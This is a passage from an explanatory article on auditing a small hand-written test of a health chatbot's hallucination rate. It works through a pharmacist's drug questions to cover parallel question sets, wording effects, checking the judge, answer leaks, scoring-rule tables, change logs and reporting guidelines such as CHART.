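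The statistics also conflict with the fourth step of the audit, because they rely on models' answers. The team can avoid this conflict by using the flags only to choose which questions to re-examine. Reviewers would see the flagged questions mixed with an equal number of unflagged ones, without the models' answers and without knowing which questions were flagged. Suppose they reject three questions, and the chatbot had hallucinated on two of them. The hallucination rate falls from 22 in 100 to 20 in 97, or 21%, and the pharmacist reports both rates.

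### A second team and a second wording

The case for a parallel test set comes from psychology, where teams that designed separate materials for the same hypothesis sometimes got significant effects in opposite directions. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on hallucination rates, so we don't know how much two careful teams would differ in their measured rates.

Suppose the second team writes 100 questions of its own and the chatbot hallucinates on 31. The gap of 9 points has a standard error of 6.2 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 100 questions each, two sets have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant. A parallel set this size can therefore expose a badly skewed test, but agreement between the sets doesn't rule out a bias of a few points.

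The obvious objection is that a second set doubles the work. It doesn't have to, because two teams can write 50 questions each. In the earlier example, a sampling error of 4 points and authors' preferences worth 5 points gave one author's set a typical error of 6.4 points. With two authors, it falls to

$$\sqrt{4^2 + \frac{5^2}{2}} \approx 5.3$$

A second author makes the result more accurate without requiring more questions. Writing a specification that another person can follow takes time, but the specification is useful in its own right.

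Testing several wordings takes even less work. The record from the pharmacy counter contains staff notes, not the patients' exact words, so the pharmacist has to decide how a patient would type each question. "What is the most paracetamol an adult can take in one day?" and "max paracetamol per day adult" are both realistic. The pharmacist registers the full sentences as the main version and writes short versions of all 100 questions before running either version.

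Suppose the chatbot gets 100 questions, each worded as a full sentence and as a short version, and hallucinates on 22 of the full sentences and 26 of the short versions. It hallucinates on both wordings of 18 questions, only on the full sentence for 4, and only on the short version for 8. If the two wordings were equally risky, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 8 would occur about 39% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the short wording is riskier. But the result changes with the wording on 12 questions, so a builder who could choose the wording question by question could report any hallucination rate from 18% to 30%.

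### Checking the judge

Two people can label 200 short answers by hand, and they probably should for a set this small. A team that runs five wordings has 500 answers and may want a model to judge them.

Chen and colleagues measured how wrong such a judge can be. On TRIVIA+, a strong commercial model agreed with the human labels on 74.9% of answers. It also overcounted hallucinations. Going by its published precision and recall, it flagged about 47% of the answers, while people had flagged about 35%.

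Checking one model against another can hide the problem. Chen and colleagues also tested a detector that used the same judging prompt with a few worked examples added. The detector appeared to be 93% accurate when they used the judge's labels as the answer key, but only 74% accurate with human labels, because the two systems were largely making the same mistakes.

Human annotators make mistakes too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were about 77% accurate, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. Drug questions should be easier to label, because some of the TRIVIA+ source documents were very long, but the error rate is still a good reason to have two people label each answer and a third settle disagreements.

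The check has to include answers that the judge cleared. Suppose the judge clears 390 of the 500 answers, and the pharmacist rereads a random 50 of these and finds 2 hallucinations. That 4% rate would add about 3 points to the overall hallucination rate, but the 95% interval for that addition runs from about 1 to 10 points. Rereading 200 answers would narrow the interval considerably.

### A baseline that cannot know the answers

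A test set can reveal its answers without its author noticing. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found this problem in research on detectors that try to recognize a hallucination from a model's internal activity. In four of the six data sets they examined, the text given to the model contained the correct and the hallucinated answer. They also tested a simple comparison of the answers' wording, which had no access to the model. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one. The comparison scored 0.98 on the popular HaluEval set, where random guessing would score 0.5.

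Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested their own detector without the leak. Its score fell from 0.96 on HaluEval to 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

The rerun is the more convincing of the two results. The word comparison uses the reference answer, so it is not strictly an uninformed baseline. The paper also gives inconsistent scores for the word comparison on HaluBench, one of the two sets supposed to be free of the leak: about 0.50 in a figure and 0.77 in a table. Chen and colleagues provide independent support, though. A detector they trained on HaluEval had an F1 score of 99.6%, but detectors of the same kind reached only 66% to 67% on two sets of naturally occurring hallucinations. HaluEval's hallucinations came from a model instructed to produce them, and they seem to be easy to recognize.

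A leak lowers the measured hallucination rate, which is the opposite of what a hard question does. The pharmacist can look for leaks by hiding the name of the drug and asking every question again. A chatbot can't know the maximum daily dose of an unnamed medicine, but it may well get "Should I take ___ with food to protect my stomach?" right, because the question suggests the answer. If the chatbot answers nine questions correctly with the drug name hidden, and answered the same nine correctly in the main run, the hallucination rate without them is 22 in 91, or 24%.

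A second baseline is a program that replies "Please ask your pharmacist" to every question. Its hallucination rate is zero even though it answers nothing, so the number of correct answers should be published as well.

### The multiverse table

The definition of a hallucination is still debatable. The registered rule counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement that the patient could act on. A narrow rule would count it only if the direct answer to the question is false, and a broad rule would count it if it contains any false or unsupported statement. Labelers can record each false or unsupported statement and its type, then apply all three rules without rereading the answers.

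Two wordings and three rules give six rates. The last two columns show the limits for the dropped questions, first for all 20 and then for the nine that are relevant according to the log.

| Wording | Scoring rule | Hallucinated, of 100 kept | Limits, all 20 dropped | Limits, 9 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | Narrow | 15% | 13–29% | 14–22% |
| **Full sentence** | **Registered** | **22%** | **18–35%** | **20–28%** |
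| Full sentence | Broad | 29% | 24–41% | 27–35% |
| Short | Narrow | 18% | 15–32% | 17–25% |
| Short | Registered | 26% | 22–38% | 24–32% |
| Short | Broad | 35% | 29–46% | 32–40% |

The log narrows the possible range of the chatbot's hallucination rate from 13–46% to 14–40%, which is still wide. In the table, changing the scoring rule from narrow to broad moves the rate by 14 to 17 points, the nine dropped questions could move it by about 8, and the wording moves it by 3 to 6. A pharmacist with limited time would therefore do better to spend it defining a hallucination than writing more paraphrases.

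Being in the middle of the table doesn't make a rate more likely to be true, and an author could widen or narrow the range by adding odd rules or leaving out awkward ones. The plan should therefore list the alternatives in advance and name one row as the registered answer. The table should include only alternatives that fit the target quantity. If the pharmacist only wants to know about false statements that patients could act on, the broad rule measures something else, and without it the highest rate among the kept questions is 26% instead of 35%.

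The table also leaves out differences between authors and sampling error, which is roughly 8 points either way for each rate. Publishing the raw counts, including abstentions, lets readers calculate rates with other denominators.

### Versions tried and later changes

Next to the table, the pharmacist reports how many earlier versions of the test they ran, so that readers can judge how much selection to suspect. Readers have to take this number on trust unless the pharmacist registered the test before the model was released. But leaving out a failed version is harder to excuse when the form requires the count.

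The change log should continue after publication, because published figures can change. The hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent "our best estimate of available model performance", but that doesn't explain why the rate fell or why the old figure returned.

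OpenAI was more specific about another number in the same post. It had raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, and said it was looking into changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't use. An explanation like that lets readers decide which figure they need. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal, but that companies should report what changed about the test whenever they revise a score.

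An entry in a change log needs the date, the old and new rates, what changed (the model, the questions, the judge or the settings) and the reason. The pharmacist's might read: "December 3. Rate fell from 22% to 21%. Removed three questions with faulty reference answers, after a review done without seeing the chatbot's answers."

### What existing guidance asks for

Much of the published advice on testing AI models is for people who use existing tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, builds on that draft and explicitly leaves out how to build one's own test. Some of its advice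 still applies to building one, such as documenting each change to a prompt or scoring rule, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and checking automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second, later NIST draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for developing customized assessments. The comment period ended on October 6, so the final version may differ. A third NIST document, AI 800-3, shows how to estimate a system's accuracy beyond the particular questions in a test, which is close to what a target quantity requires. It uses statistical models that account for differences in difficulty between questions.

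*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) covers construction in more detail. It scores 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, including whether experts took part and whether the developers addressed sensitivity to wording, validated the automatic scoring, and reported how well random guessing would do. Most of the 24 did not report statistical significance, and Carro and colleagues note that 17 lacked easy-to-run scripts for reproducing the results. Reuel and colleagues also recommend labelling a test as a new version when faulty questions are removed, but they did not score this or other practices that depend on context or are hard for outsiders to verify.

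CHART, a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, is the closest match to the pharmacist's project. It has 12 items and 39 subitems, and six medical journals published it simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogs such guidelines. Researchers who follow the *CHART Checklist* report how their prompts evolved, where they came from, who worked on them and whether patients were involved. They also report the date of each query and whether each prompt had its own chat session. Researchers already use CHART for small hand-built sets. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* used it to structure a report on 61 prompts about bacterial vaginosis, and *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* cites it in a study of 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children.

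A pharmacist who follows the audit would already have logged most of what these CHART items require. The audit also requires measuring how much the choices change the hallucination rate. A paper that fully describes how its prompts evolved may still not show whether another set of prompts would have given 15% or 35%.

### A short version for one person

Most people who write 100 questions for their own use have no second team and no budget. A reduced audit needs one colleague and a spreadsheet:

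- Write one paragraph with the target quantity, the denominator and the rules for dropping questions. File it on a public registry before the first run.
- Keep every drafted question in the spreadsheet, with a column for the reason if it goes.
- Ask the colleague to write 25 of the 100 questions from the paragraph alone, and to answer 20 of the others without seeing the reference answers.
- Label the chatbot's answers by hand, and have the colleague relabel a random 30 without seeing the first labels.
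- Report the counts, the limits for the dropped questions and the number of versions tried.

With the colleague's 25 questions, this audit would detect a difference between authors only if it were about 19 points or more. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, double-checking 20 of them will find no errors more than a third of the time. The audit also has no paraphrase panel and no search for leaks, although hiding the drug names takes little extra work.

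If even this is too much, the column for dropped questions is the part to keep. It takes a few seconds per question, and in the worked example it cut the uncertainty from dropped questions from 17 points to 8. The pharmacist's result would then fit in a short note:

> The chatbot hallucinated on 22 of 100 questions (95% interval 15% to 31%). The author drafted 120 questions and dropped 20 before seeing any answers. Nine of the 20 belonged in the test, so the rate for all relevant questions is between 20% and 28%, not counting sampling error. This was the only version of the test.
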